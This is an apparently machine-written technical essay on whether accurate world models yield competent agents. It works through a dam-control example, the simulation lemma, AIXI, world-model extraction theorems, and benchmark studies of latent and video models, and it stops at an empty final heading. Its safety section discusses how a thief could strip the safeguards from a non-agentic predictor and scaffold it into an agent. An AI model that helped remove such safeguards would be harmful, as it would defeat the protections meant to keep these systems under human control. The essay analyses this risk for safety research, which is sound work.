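# Does Predictive Accuracy Transfer to Competent Agency?

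## What separates a predictor from an agent?

In machine learning, a predictor is a system that assigns probabilities to observations or statements. Weather models are predictors, and so is a language model that has learned only to continue text. An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses actions and pursues a goal. Engineers have long combined the two by using a model of a machine or process to control it. Some recent predictors cover a large share of what an agent would need to know, and some of their developers do not want an agent at all. The question is how much of an agent's competence a very good predictor already has. Competence here means reaching varied goals reliably, and it is measured by success rather than prediction scores.

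Suppose a dam's staff have spent thirty years logging rainfall, river levels and every gate setting the operators chose. An engineer trains a model on the logs, and it forecasts floods in the town below better than the operators do. The owner now proposes to let the model run the gates. The owner can't tell whether that is wise from the model's forecasting record alone, however good it is.

### States, actions and plans

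The *state* of an environment is everything about the present that affects what happens next, such as the water in the reservoir, the wetness of the soil upstream and the positions of the gates. An *action* is a choice available to the system, such as raising gate two by half a metre. A *transition probability*, usually written P(s′ | s, a), is the probability that the next state is s′, given current state s and action a. A *reward* is a number that scores each step, high when the town does not flood and lower when the dam wastes water needed in August.

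A *policy* is a rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does next. The operators' handbook is a policy, and so is a neural network that takes in gauge readings and puts out a gate setting. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives the textbook account, in which the agent's problem is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

A *planner* is a procedure that compares candidate actions by their predicted consequences and picks one. Not every policy contains a planner. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates the difference with chess, where one program searches a tree of possible moves and another, a trained network, outputs a move immediately.

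The *horizon* is the number of steps in a plan. A planner that sets a gate every hour through a three-day storm has a horizon of 72. With three settings to choose from each hour, there are 3⁷² possible plans, a 35-digit number that is too large for any planner to compare them all.

### Three models from one set of logs

The simplest model the engineer could build takes the history so far and predicts what comes next, with no input for the gate setting about to be chosen. Its forecasts depend on the gates all the same, because the logs hold the operators' habits along with the weather. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that such models implicitly average over the behaviour in their data. For a history h and an outcome o, the average is

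P(o | h) = Σₐ P(a | h) · P(o | h, a),

where P(a | h) is how often the operators chose action a after a history like h. Replace the operators, and the forecast goes wrong although the river obeys the same physics.

A second model takes the recorded action as an extra input. It outputs P(flood | gates open), the probability of a flood given that the logs show open gates. This is an *observational prediction*. A planner needs an *interventional prediction*, the probability of a flood if somebody opens the gates, regardless of why operators opened them in the past. The third kind of model outputs this probability, written P(flood | do(gates open)).

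The two can differ badly. Suppose a storm gathers upstream on one day in five, and the operators hear of it by telephone. The call never enters the logs. To make room in the reservoir, they open the gates early on 90% of storm days and 10% of calm days. On a storm day the town floods with probability 30% if the gates opened early and 60% if they stayed shut. On a calm day the figures are 1% and 2%. Early opening therefore halves the risk in either kind of weather. The three models, each perfectly accurate, give these chances of a flood:

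| Model | Gates opened early | Gates kept shut |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts what comes next, no gate input | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Predicts what comes next, given the recorded gate setting | 21.1% | 3.6% |
| Predicts the result of setting the gates | 6.8% | 13.6% |

In the logs, opening the gates early looks about six times as dangerous as leaving them shut, because the operators opened them when trouble was coming. A planner that relied on these figures would keep the gates shut and double the risk to the town. Testing the model on more days from the same logs would not expose the mistake, because the same operators were still deciding when to open the gates based on the same kind of telephone calls.

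*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that in robotics, conditioning on recorded actions does not isolate their effects, because unobserved conditions may influence both the choice of action and the outcome. The field's terms make this easy to overlook. A *world model* is a learned model of how an environment changes that can simulate what comes next, and an *action-conditioned model* is a world model that takes a candidate action as an input. But taking an action as an input does not determine whether the model's prediction is observational or interventional. That depends on how the people or machines in the data chose their actions, and on what the data leave out.

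*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) proves that predictors that do not condition on the candidate action have an error in their predictions for particular actions, and more data cannot remove it. In the dam example, the true interventional chances for the two actions are 6.8% and 13.6%, so any single forecast must miss one of them by at least 3.4 percentage points. Yu treats causal identification, which means establishing that the data determine the action's effect, as a separate requirement.

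### What the forecaster still lacks

Even a flawless interventional model does not move the dam's gates by itself. Someone has to specify which actions are possible, taking into account that gate three has been stuck since spring. Someone also has to supply a goal. A dam has several, such as keeping the town dry, supplying irrigation water and generating electricity, and flood probabilities do not rank them. Finally, there has to be a way to compare actions, which takes substantial computation over 72 steps.

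The system also needs memory. The gauges show the water level but not how much rain the soil upstream has already absorbed, so the best gate setting depends on last week's rain as well as this morning's reading. In Murphy's description, the agent keeps an internal state and updates it after each action and observation. Finally, a system that controls the gates works in a *closed loop*, where its actions determine its next observations, while a forecaster working from logs never affects what it sees next. A few unusual decisions can bring the reservoir to levels that the operators never let it reach. Feedback can also be useful. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that an action may have epistemic value as well as instrumental value. For instance, raising a gate slightly would reveal how fast the channel below fills.

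LawZero, the AI safety organisation that Yoshua Bengio founded, divides the matter up differently. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, rest agency on three pillars, each a matter of degree:

- *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a number, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
- *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it, because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier whose training rewards only accurate probabilities does not, but one that gives double weight to one class does.
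- *Intelligence* covers learning, memory, and the ability to reason from what one knows.

An entity is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three, and Fornasiere and colleagues argue that removing any one substantially reduces the risk.

On this account the dam model has some intelligence, almost no affordances and no goal. Memory is part of intelligence by definition, and comparing actions seems to be too, since *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, an earlier statement of the same programme, treats planning as a form of reasoning that predicts which series of actions would work best. If that is right, a system with very high intelligence in LawZero's sense already has most of the difficult part of agency, and an outsider might supply the affordances and the goal. Fornasiere and colleagues accept this for language models. They write that a model of human text has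 no goals as a predictor but can "easily" acquire them through further training or through a *scaffold*, meaning ordinary code around the model that calls it repeatedly and connects its outputs to tools. The disagreement is about how good such a system would be at reaching a goal once it has one.

### Three views of how much carries over

According to the *strong transfer claim*, building the world model is the hard part of building an agent, and the rest takes little extra work. Bengio came close to making this claim in an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, recorded in April 2026. He argued that one can ask an honest predictor how likely an action is to achieve a user's goal and a safety goal, and that by asking such questions "you can actually just produce a policy out of it". This is nearly a complete method for making a single decision, since one can ask about each gate setting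 and choose the one with the best answer.

Bengio, however, was discussing whether a policy can be obtained, not how good it would be. The predictor's answer also depends on the policy assumed for all later steps, because whether opening the gates now keeps the town dry depends on who closes them tonight. If the old operators' policy is assumed, the answer identifies the best first move for a dam that they will keep running.

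*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel) proves that any agent able to generalise across multi-step goal-directed tasks must have learned a predictive model of its environment. A world model is therefore necessary for general agency, but the theorem leaves open whether one is anywhere near sufficient, so it does not support the strong claim.

The *sceptical claim* is that acting is a separate competence, which a predictor does not automatically have. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* contains what is probably the clearest example of this, though it uses the example for another purpose. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, and that page is a perfect world model of the game. Playing Go is harder than modelling it, since strong play takes large neural networks and perfect play is still computationally out of reach.

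Defenders of transfer can fairly reply that a predictor able to accurately give the probability of winning after each legal move would be a superb Go player with almost nothing added. The paper separates a compact world model from an "inference machine" that uses it to answer questions, and it places the heavy computation in the inference machine. So the dispute is partly about what "predictor" covers. It could mean a system that has only the rules, which is far from competent play, or one that can accurately answer any question about their consequences, which is close to it. Real predictors lie somewhere between, and their average accuracy on ordinary questions is a poor guide to how close they are to competent play.

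Sceptics also point out that an agent has many parts. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts one-step prediction and long action-conditioned simulation at separate levels of capability, and treats even the stronger as one component of an agent, alongside memory, tool use and the ability to reflect on failures. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, went further in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, saying that large language models do not predict what will happen next and so have no ground truth to learn from. Patel replied that a model will predict what a user is likely to say if asked. Whoever is right, Sutton's objection is to predicting text rather than to prediction in general, so it does not apply to the dam model, whose predicted river levels are checked against gauge readings.

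That leads to the *conditional claim* that transfer depends on what the system learned to predict and from which data. Yu's result and the reversal in the dam figures are both reasons to believe it. *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains* (2026) reaches a similar view from robotics, arguing that "prediction becomes useful when it is connected to intervention". A realistic video of the future is of little use for choosing an action if it does not distinguish feasible actions from infeasible ones, while a crude risk score can be valuable if it changes what the robot does. The conditional claim initially looks the most plausible of the three. It is also the easiest to leave vague, and it is uninformative unless its defenders name the conditions and estimate how often real predictors meet them.

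Language models began as text predictors and now use tools and carry out long tasks. But as Zhu notes, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning came in between, so their success does not show how much the prediction contributed. Wang and colleagues set a fairer test, calling a world model "actionable" if the same decision-maker, with the same computing budget, gets better results with the model's predictions than without them.

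### Why the answer matters for safety

Some proposals for safe AI depend on keeping a powerful predictor from being an agent. The best developed is LawZero's Scientist AI, a system meant to estimate how probable statements are while having no stake in the outcome. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that the right kind of training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous goals of its own. Their argument covers only the predictor itself, not its misuse by people or the safety of any agent built around it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* had already warned that bad actors could turn the non-agentic system into an agent without safeguards.

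How serious that warning is depends on which of the three claims is true. If the strong claim is true, a thief who obtained the predictor without its safeguards would have most of a capable agent, and safety would depend more on security and access rules than on the predictor's lack of goals. If the sceptical claim is true, the thief would still face a large engineering project, but so would LawZero, which also wants to build a safe agent on top of the predictor. If the conditional claim is true, the risk depends on which queries the predictor can answer. This is awkward for the design because the predictor's first intended use is as a guardrail that estimates whether a proposed action would cause harm. That is an interventional prediction, and a planner needs the same kind of prediction to work out whether an action would achieve a goal.

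## What does theory promise if an accurate model is given to a planner?

Suppose the dam's engineer has solved the problems described so far, so that the model accurately predicts the effects of interventions, the gauges measure the full state, and the owner has settled on a reward. A planner searches the model for the policy with the highest expected score and runs it on the real dam. How much worse can that policy perform than the best achievable one?

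### How prediction errors become planning losses

The standard answer is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 while studying exploration. It applies to tasks with no fixed end, in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99 and the hourly reward is between 0 and 1, running a dam perfectly forever gives a total reward of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. This total, 1/(1 − γ), is also the effective horizon, roughly the number of hours that matter.

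The lemma measures the model's error by *total variation*, the largest difference between any event's probability under the model and its true probability. Let ε be the largest total variation at any state and action. If ε is 0.001, the model's probability for any event in the next hour is within 0.1 percentage points of the true probability, whatever the state of the river and the position of the gates.

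Now fix a policy. Let V be its true expected score from each state, V̂ the score the model predicts, and D the largest gap between the two. Each score equals the reward now plus γ times the average score of the next state. The rewards are the same in both cases and cancel, which leaves

V − V̂ = γ(P − P̂)V + γP̂(V − V̂),

where P averages over next states with the true probabilities and P̂ with the model's. The term with (P − P̂) is the cost of one wrong step. Since V lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), that cost is at most γε/(1 − γ). The other term is the gap remaining at the next state, so it is at most γD. Hence D ≤ γε/(1 − γ) + γD, and rearranging gives the lemma:

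D ≤ γε / (1 − γ)².

With ε = 0.001, the value error is at most 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001, or 9.9 points out of 100. The planner loses at most twice that, 19.8 points, because its value estimate may be 9.9 points too high for the policy it picks and 9.9 points too low for the best policy. This guarantee holds for any reward in the allowed range.

The guarantee also disappears quickly. With ε = 0.01, the limit on the planner's loss is 198 points when only 100 are possible, so it guarantees nothing. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes this to the square in the formula: a task with twice the effective horizon needs a model about four times as accurate. Mistakes about the reward matter much less. Misjudging every hour's reward by 0.001 shifts a policy's score by at most 0.1 points.

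Some of the pessimism comes from how the bound is derived. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the derivation lets the model misplace another ε of probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 1. The paper corrects this and proves that its new limit on the value error is the smallest possible. That limit is 9.0 points at ε = 0.001 and 49.7 points at ε = 0.01. Doubling these for the planner gives 18.0 and 99.5 points, so at ε = 0.01 the limit still guarantees almost nothing.

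A small example shows that such losses can occur. Suppose two ways of running the gates both earn a point an hour until the dam fails for good. The cautious way never causes a failure, while the bold way causes one with probability 0.2% an hour. The model estimates 0.1% for both, so each estimate is off by only 0.001. It therefore scores both at 91.0 points, when their true scores are 100 and 83.5, and a planner that breaks the tie at random may lose 16.5 points. If the bold way fails 2% of the time and the model estimates 1% for both, the possible loss is 66.4 points.

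Most errors do less harm than the lemma's worst-case limit, because a planner only needs to rank policies correctly. For example, a model that underestimates the value of every policy by the same amount causes no loss. The limit is therefore a poor forecast of what a typical planner will lose.

The bound is also hard to apply in practice because ε covers every state and action, while a training score is an average over logged data. The *Survey*'s version for average error adds a term that grows as the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) instead averages the error over the states and actions the new policy visits inside the model, which makes the constant twice as large. Under both versions, the dam model has to be accurate in the conditions the planner will create in the reservoir, and the operators' logs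 may contain few hours of such conditions. Planners also tend to seek out states where the model's errors make a plan look better than it is. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that the bound can't be tightened much further, so further gains must come from changing the model's training objective.

### An ideal predictor with an exhaustive planner

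AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, takes the same division between model and planner to its limit. The predictor comes from *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised method that entertains every computable explanation of a sequence of data, gives more initial weight to explanations with shorter programs, and shifts weight towards those that predict the data well. Hutter applied it to environments. In each cycle, as *Quantum AIXI* (2025) describes the standard version, the agent chooses an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. AIXI's world model is a weighted mixture of all the candidate environments ν:

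ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ_ν w(ν) · ν(percepts | actions).

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy for ξ. The planner considers every action it could take now, averages over every percept that might follow, considers every next action after each percept, and so on to the end of its horizon. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

AIXI is close to an ideal case for the strong transfer claim. Everything it learns about the world, including which events bring reward, is in its predictor, ξ. The planner contributes no knowledge and can be defined in one line. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats universal AI of this kind, where an agent is a predictor plus a short fixed procedure, as the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence.

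The procedure can be written in a few lines, but it takes far too much computation to run. If the dam has three gate settings and the gauges can show ten different readings each hour, a 72-hour plan involves 30⁷² branches, a number with 107 digits. The earlier count of 3⁷² plans left out the readings, but a planner that reacts to the weather has to account for each possible one.

Even with unlimited time, ideal planning is harder than ideal prediction. A quantity is *limit computable* if some program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, though we may not be able to tell when it has settled. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that Solomonoff's predictor is limit computable, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not. They also constructed a limit-computable agent that comes within any chosen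 margin of AIXI's expected reward. Accepting slightly less reward than AIXI's therefore removes this gap, but limit computability ignores running time, even if a computation would take longer than the age of the universe.

Solomonoff induction converges to correct predictions whenever a computable process generates the data. But *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI may never converge to acting optimally if its starting weights are badly chosen. This can happen because AIXI's actions determine its data. If the weights strongly favour the false theory that opening gate two destroys the dam, AIXI will never open the gate and never learn that the theory is wrong. It could predict everything it observes and still run the dam badly. The simulation lemma has the same weakness, because it requires the model to be right about actions that nobody has tried.

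Some variants avoid the exhaustive search. Self-AIXI, described in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), predicts its own future behaviour and estimates the value of each action from experience. The agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* has no environment model and directly predicts the total reward over the next several steps. Both replace much of the planning with a harder prediction problem. They also tie the predictions to one reward. If an owner who wanted to keep the town dry now wants electricity, a forecast of water levels is still useful, but a forecast of the old reward is not.

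### What competent agents must contain

The theorem on general agents from the previous section runs in the other direction, from competence to a model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions. The transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives goals instead of a built-in reward. Goals such as "reach this state eventually" or "reach that state next" can be strung into sequences or offered as alternatives. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

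The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Here δ is its failure rate relative to an optimal agent. Richens and colleagues place no condition on how the agent works or how anyone trained it, beyond assuming that it does not randomise. They prove that its policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with error

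|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof contains a procedure for extracting the model, which amounts to offering the agent bets. Suppose we want to know how likely gate two is to jam when raised. The agent must raise the gate fifty times, returning to the same starting state after each attempt. Its first action must show whether it is betting that the gate will jam at most r times or more than r times, and it succeeds if that bet is correct. As r increases, a competent agent should switch from "more than r" to "at most r" near the median number of jams. If it switches at r = 15, the probability of a jam is about 0.3. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, and the error bound allows for that.

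For a transition with P = 0.5, a depth of 50 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is √(0.5 / 44.1), or about 0.11. The agent's implied estimate of the probability must therefore lie between 0.39 and 0.61. For an event with probability 0.001, the same depth and failure rate give a bound of 0.0067, nearly seven times the probability itself, so a competent agent may not know how likely a rare dam failure is.

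When a transition has two equally likely outcomes, an error of 0.11 in the probability is also a total variation of 0.11, which is about a hundred times too large for the simulation lemma to give the guarantee worked out above. To bring the error bound down to 0.001 at the same failure rate, the agent would have to handle goals of depth about 556,000. So even a perfect planner is not guaranteed to act competently when given a model extracted from a competent agent.

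The bounds may be loose in practice. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified extraction procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with low average error, and the error fell with depth at the predicted rate.

Depth also matters because an agent whose goals concern only the next step needs no world model. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from the policy of such a *myopic* agent, even if it is optimal. An agent choosing the gate setting most likely to keep the town dry for the next hour needs to know only which setting is best, not whether the chance is 60% or 99%. It needs a model when it must chain steps together and weigh one risk against another.

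*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions by allowing agents to randomise and to observe the state imperfectly. The resulting bound is weaker, about 0.19 instead of 0.11 for P = 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of depth 51. The failure rate must also be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always gets at least half the best achievable chance of success, yet nothing can be learned from its choices.

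The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds, because the goals still refer to the true states. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, since the agent can achieve such a goal without knowing that it has. In the proof, the agent picks a bet and then moves at random, so only the initial choice reflects its knowledge. Cifuentes acknowledges that if the goals referred to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent might not need to know the true probabilities. That case is more realistic for an agent that has to learn from its own observations.

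*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka et al., 2026) studies agents that must do well in several versions of an environment without being told which one they are in. If two versions require different actions at the same point, a near-optimal agent's memory must distinguish them. In the test environment, a corridor leads to a fork, and the up and down controls are swapped in one of the two versions. An agent without memory reached its goal 19% of the time, worse than the 50% it would have achieved by always committing to one branch. An agent that could see its last three steps reached it 88% of the time. After the agents with memory had tried one branch and come back, a simple classifier could identify the version from their internal states with at least 97% accuracy.

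### Why a model does not imply competence

The transfer claim needs the converse of these theorems, that a model implies competence. But dam operators who have a perfect model of the river and still set the gates at random are not competent. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may have learned a world model and still fail through errors in planning. They also describe training a general agent as "at least as hard (and possibly much harder)" than learning an accurate model.

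Their theorem does give defenders of transfer a reason to think the model is valuable. If every general agent must acquire one, then anyone who already has a good predictor has completed a step that no competitor can skip. The theorem does not establish how much of the total work that step represents.

Yamin and colleagues' experiment contains a small example of the gap between prediction and action. One of their agents, a recurrent network, received the version of the environment as an input. A separate decoder used the agent's internal state and chosen action to predict the next position at the fork, and it made no errors. Yet the agent reached its goal only 78% of the time, while a simpler network with the same input always did. The 78% is uncertain because each agent had only eight training runs, and it is unsurprising that the decoder could recover information supplied as an input. Still,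 the agent had all the information it needed to choose correctly, and training did not reliably teach it to do so.

The rules of chess, like those of Go, are a perfect world model, so ε = 0 in the simulation lemma. The lemma then guarantees zero loss, which means perfect play, but only for a planner that can compare every line of play to its end. If a typical position has thirty legal moves and a game lasts eighty moves, counting both sides, there are about 10¹¹⁸ lines to compare. A program that has the rules and nothing else can only pick legal moves at random, and it will lose to a beginner.

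Real chess programs supplement the rules with a search procedure, which selects the lines worth following, and an evaluation function, which estimates who is winning where the search stops. Murphy lists AlphaZero as a tree search of this kind, and MuZero as a version that also learns the world model. AlphaZero learned its evaluation function by playing against itself, and the rules alone were enough to generate those games. So the rules contained all the *information* needed for superhuman chess, but it took an enormous amount of computation to turn that information into an evaluation function.

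The best move against perfect play depends only on the rules, so the example works without a model of the opponent. One could call the rules an incomplete model, because the opponent is also part of the environment. A good model of the opponent would help, but the program would still have to find the line of play that exploits the opponent's weaknesses.

 

### What planning costs, and how often one has to pay

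The amount of computation planning needs depends on the environment. When the states are few and visible, planning takes little computation. *Dynamic programming* works backwards from the end, computing the value of every action in every state from the values one step later. For 20 states and five actions, that takes about 2,000 multiplications per step, so a 72-step plan needs 144,000. But a dam with ten gauges that each show 100 levels has 10²⁰ states, which is far too many for this method. Planning is harder still when states are hidden. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning with hidden states over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP.

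Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to formalizing the chess argument. They build environments around 3-SAT, the problem of setting many yes-or-no variables to satisfy a long list of conditions. Checking a proposed solution is easy, and so is simulating the environment, because a very shallow circuit can represent the whole model. Representing the optimal policy is NP-complete, so no efficient procedure can compute it in every case unless P = NP. This is a worst-case result, and real tasks often have structure that a planner can use. But it does rule out a general guarantee that a planner can turn a simple, perfect model into good actions with little computation.

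In some environments, the model and the optimal policy are both simple, but the exact value of acting optimally is hard to compute. Predicting the probability of success can therefore be harder than choosing the right action.

Defenders of transfer can reasonably reply that one model serves many goals. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate model is enough to find a good policy for any well-defined objective, without further interaction with the environment or task-specific data. The dam's engineer can plan for flood safety this year and for electricity the next without collecting another thirty years of logs. Murphy distinguishes planning at the moment of decision from background planning, which uses the model to generate simulated experience for training a policy in advance. With background planning, the engineer does most of the computation once for each goal and can then act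 quickly.

An accurate model saves data, but the planner has to repeat the computation when the goal changes. For example, a chess evaluation function that estimates the chance of winning is a poor guide for a player who needs only a draw, so it has to be adapted even though the rules are the same. Cheaper computing deepens an exhaustive search only slowly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. With thirty branches per step, that allows one more step of lookahead every two and a half years. Most of the progress has to come from better search and evaluation, which means learning what to ignore, and an accurate model does not provide that by itself.

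## Do more accurate predictors control better in experiments?

The simulation lemma guarantees a planner's performance only if the model is accurate in every state and for every action. In practice, models are scored on their average accuracy, and engineers usually assume that the model with the better average will control better. Researchers have tested this assumption many times since 2020, and it often fails.

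Suppose the dam's engineer has two models of the river level below the gates. Model A is off by 1 cm in 99% of hours and by 60 cm in the remaining 1%, when a storm is near its peak. Model B is always off by 5 cm. The engineer picks A because its average error is 1.6 cm, about a third of B's. But whether the town floods depends only on how the gates are set in the peak hours, when A's error is twelve times B's.

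*Objective mismatch* is the problem that training lowers a model's average prediction error, while control depends on accuracy at the points where a different prediction would change the decision. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* and tested for it on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged figure run. They trained 1,000 models for the first task and 2,400 for the second, used them for planning, and compared each model's reward with its likelihood score, which is higher when the model gives more probability to what happened next.

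Models that scored better on test data from expert runs tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear trend for scores on data spread over all possible states. This would be expected if only some states matter, since expert runs stay close to the states that a good controller visits.

Lambert and colleagues also took a pole-balancing model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood score. The reward fell to 98, and the score improved slightly. Because they searched for such a model deliberately, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one, but it does show that a model with a good score can still control poorly. The reward and the score also peaked at different times in ordinary training.

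The proposed remedy was to give more weight to errors near the expert's path. This helped the planner learn from less data, but it requires knowing the best path in advance. Models trained only on points very close to that path did worse, because a real controller strays from it.

### When extra accuracy stops helping

Many recent world models predict a compressed internal description of the next camera image, called a *latent*, instead of its pixels. The best-known design is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). Since each model learns its own latents, its prediction error has no obvious physical meaning. To give the error a physical meaning, Cheung and He (2026, *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*) trained a small decoder to read physical quantities, such as a block's position, from the latents of real images. They then froze the decoder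 and applied it to the model's predicted latents.

To change the accuracy, they trained existing JEPA models for five more epochs, meaning five more passes through the data, and repeated this with three random seeds. After each epoch they measured the error one step ahead. They also gave the model to an unchanged planner and counted how often it reached its goal. In PushT, a task in which the planner pushes a T-shaped block into place, the results were:

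| Extra epochs | Change in prediction error | Planning success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 90.0% |
| 1 | −32.0% | 94.4% |
| 2 | −36.8% | 93.6% |
| 3 | −37.9% | 94.2% |
| 4 | −39.3% | 94.7% |
| 5 | −39.7% | 94.7% |

Across the fifteen models saved after the first epoch, the correlation between error and success was essentially zero (−0.010). Including the starting model changes it to −0.88, which would suggest that accuracy predicts success well. Cheung and He rely on the first figure because the second comes entirely from a single jump between the starting model and the later ones.

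However, the flat stretch is weaker evidence than it looks. If a given reduction in error had continued to raise success as much as it did in the first epoch, the last four epochs would have added about 1.1 percentage points. Success changed by +2.0, 0 and −1.3 points in the three training runs over those epochs, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of that size.

The result from TwoRoom, where the planner steers through a doorway, is more persuasive. Extra training removed 93% of the prediction error, and the success rate changed by −0.7 points (95% interval −4.2 to +3.1). Success could have risen, since the starting model failed on 12% to 18% of attempts, depending on the seed. But that model's typical position error was already about a tenth of the standard deviation of positions in the data, which may have been small enough for finding a doorway. If so, the remaining failures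 had a cause that better one-step prediction could not fix.

Other studies of latent models find similar gaps between prediction accuracy and control. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) found that, in a simulated lunar lander, prediction error kept falling during training while the planner's score could rise and then collapse. An independent replication on TwoRoom, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), found that choosing among three models by one-step error would have selected the worst one for distant goals. This could easily be a coincidence, since there were only three models and they also differed in how much history they took in.

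*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) provides the most informative comparison, measuring accuracy in two ways on the same models. Success had a rank correlation of 0.024 with the usual prediction loss and 0.62 with the accuracy of multi-step predictions in states the planner could reach. So accuracy did matter for control, but the usual loss measured it on the wrong predictions.

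### Do better-looking videos make better plans?

Video generators are perhaps the most impressive predictors of the physical world, and several companies present them as world models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *World-in-World*, tested whether they help an agent act. In their set-up, one system proposes several plans, the video model generates what the agent would see under each, and another system scores the results. The agent carries out the best plan, looks again and repeats the process. They used four closed-loop environments:

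- In *active recognition*, the agent moves around to identify an object that is partly hidden or seen from an awkward angle (551 episodes).
- In *image-goal navigation*, it has to find the place where a given photograph was taken (144 episodes).
- In *embodied question answering*, it explores a home to answer a question about it (184 questions).
- In *robotic manipulation*, it controls a robot arm in four tasks (50 episodes each).

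This is close to the fair test of an "actionable" world model described earlier, since the same decision-maker acts with and without the predictions, although simulating the plans takes extra computation. With a large vision-language model as the decision-maker, the best video models raised recognition from 50.3% to 64.8% and navigation from 35.4% to 46.5%. The answer score rose only from 45.7 to 48.6. Manipulation success rose from 44.5% to 46.5%, or four more successes in 200 attempts. Zhang and colleagues attribute this small gain to the difficulty of predicting contact between objects. A weaker decision-maker gained much more on manipulation from the same kind of help, rising from 24.0% to 44.7%.

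These results are evidence for transfer, since models originally built to generate video improved decisions. But the visual quality of the video was a poor guide to how much a model would help. In active recognition, scores for beauty and image quality were only weakly related to success. A measure that Zhang and colleagues call controllability was more closely related to success. It compares the predicted view after an action with the view the action actually produces, so it is a kind of prediction accuracy, conditioned on the action.

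Zhang and colleagues also compared two ways of improving a video model: starting from a better generator, and training the existing one on recorded actions and their results. Increasing the number of action examples from 400 to 80,000 raised the active recognition score of Wan2.1, a generator with 14 billion parameters, from 60.3% to 63.3%, and that of the much smaller SVD from 56.8% to 61.0%. Wan2.2, which had seen far more web video than Wan2.1, did about as well as Wan2.1 after both had trained on 40,000 action examples. They conclude that adding action data is more effective than starting from a better generator.

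Training on action data helped some models, but the comparison does not establish that it helps in general. The best score on active recognition, 64.8%, came from Runway Gen4, a commercial generator that had not been trained on action data. The models that had been trained on it also received panoramic images, while the others received only the front view. When the trained models were limited to the front view, action data still raised Wan2.1's score from 58.3% to 62.3%, but it raised SVD's only from 57.7% to 57.9%.

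*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a check with different tasks and models. It rated 14 world models on 16 measures of video quality and averaged these into one score. The score correlated at 0.825 with human ratings of the videos, 0.600 with the models' usefulness for generating robot training data, and only 0.360 with success when the models planned a robot's actions.

Only six of the models were tested on planning, so the correlation of 0.36 has a wide 95% interval, from about −0.64 to 0.91, and is compatible with almost any relationship. The planning test also depended on a second network that inferred the robot's actions from the generated video, and that network may have caused some of the failures.

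The individual measures are more informative than the average. Google's Veo 3.1 scored 0.66 on image quality and 0.12 on how closely the robot arm followed its true path. CtrlWorld, a model that receives the robot's actions as input, scored 0.35 and 0.48 on the same measures. Shang and colleagues also used CtrlWorld to estimate the success rates of various robot policies, and the estimates correlated strongly with results in a physics simulator. But the six planners succeeded on at most 20% of attempts at one task and 35% at the other, while a policy trained directly for the tasks succeeded on 77% and 66%.

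### Does learning to predict teach a language model to act?

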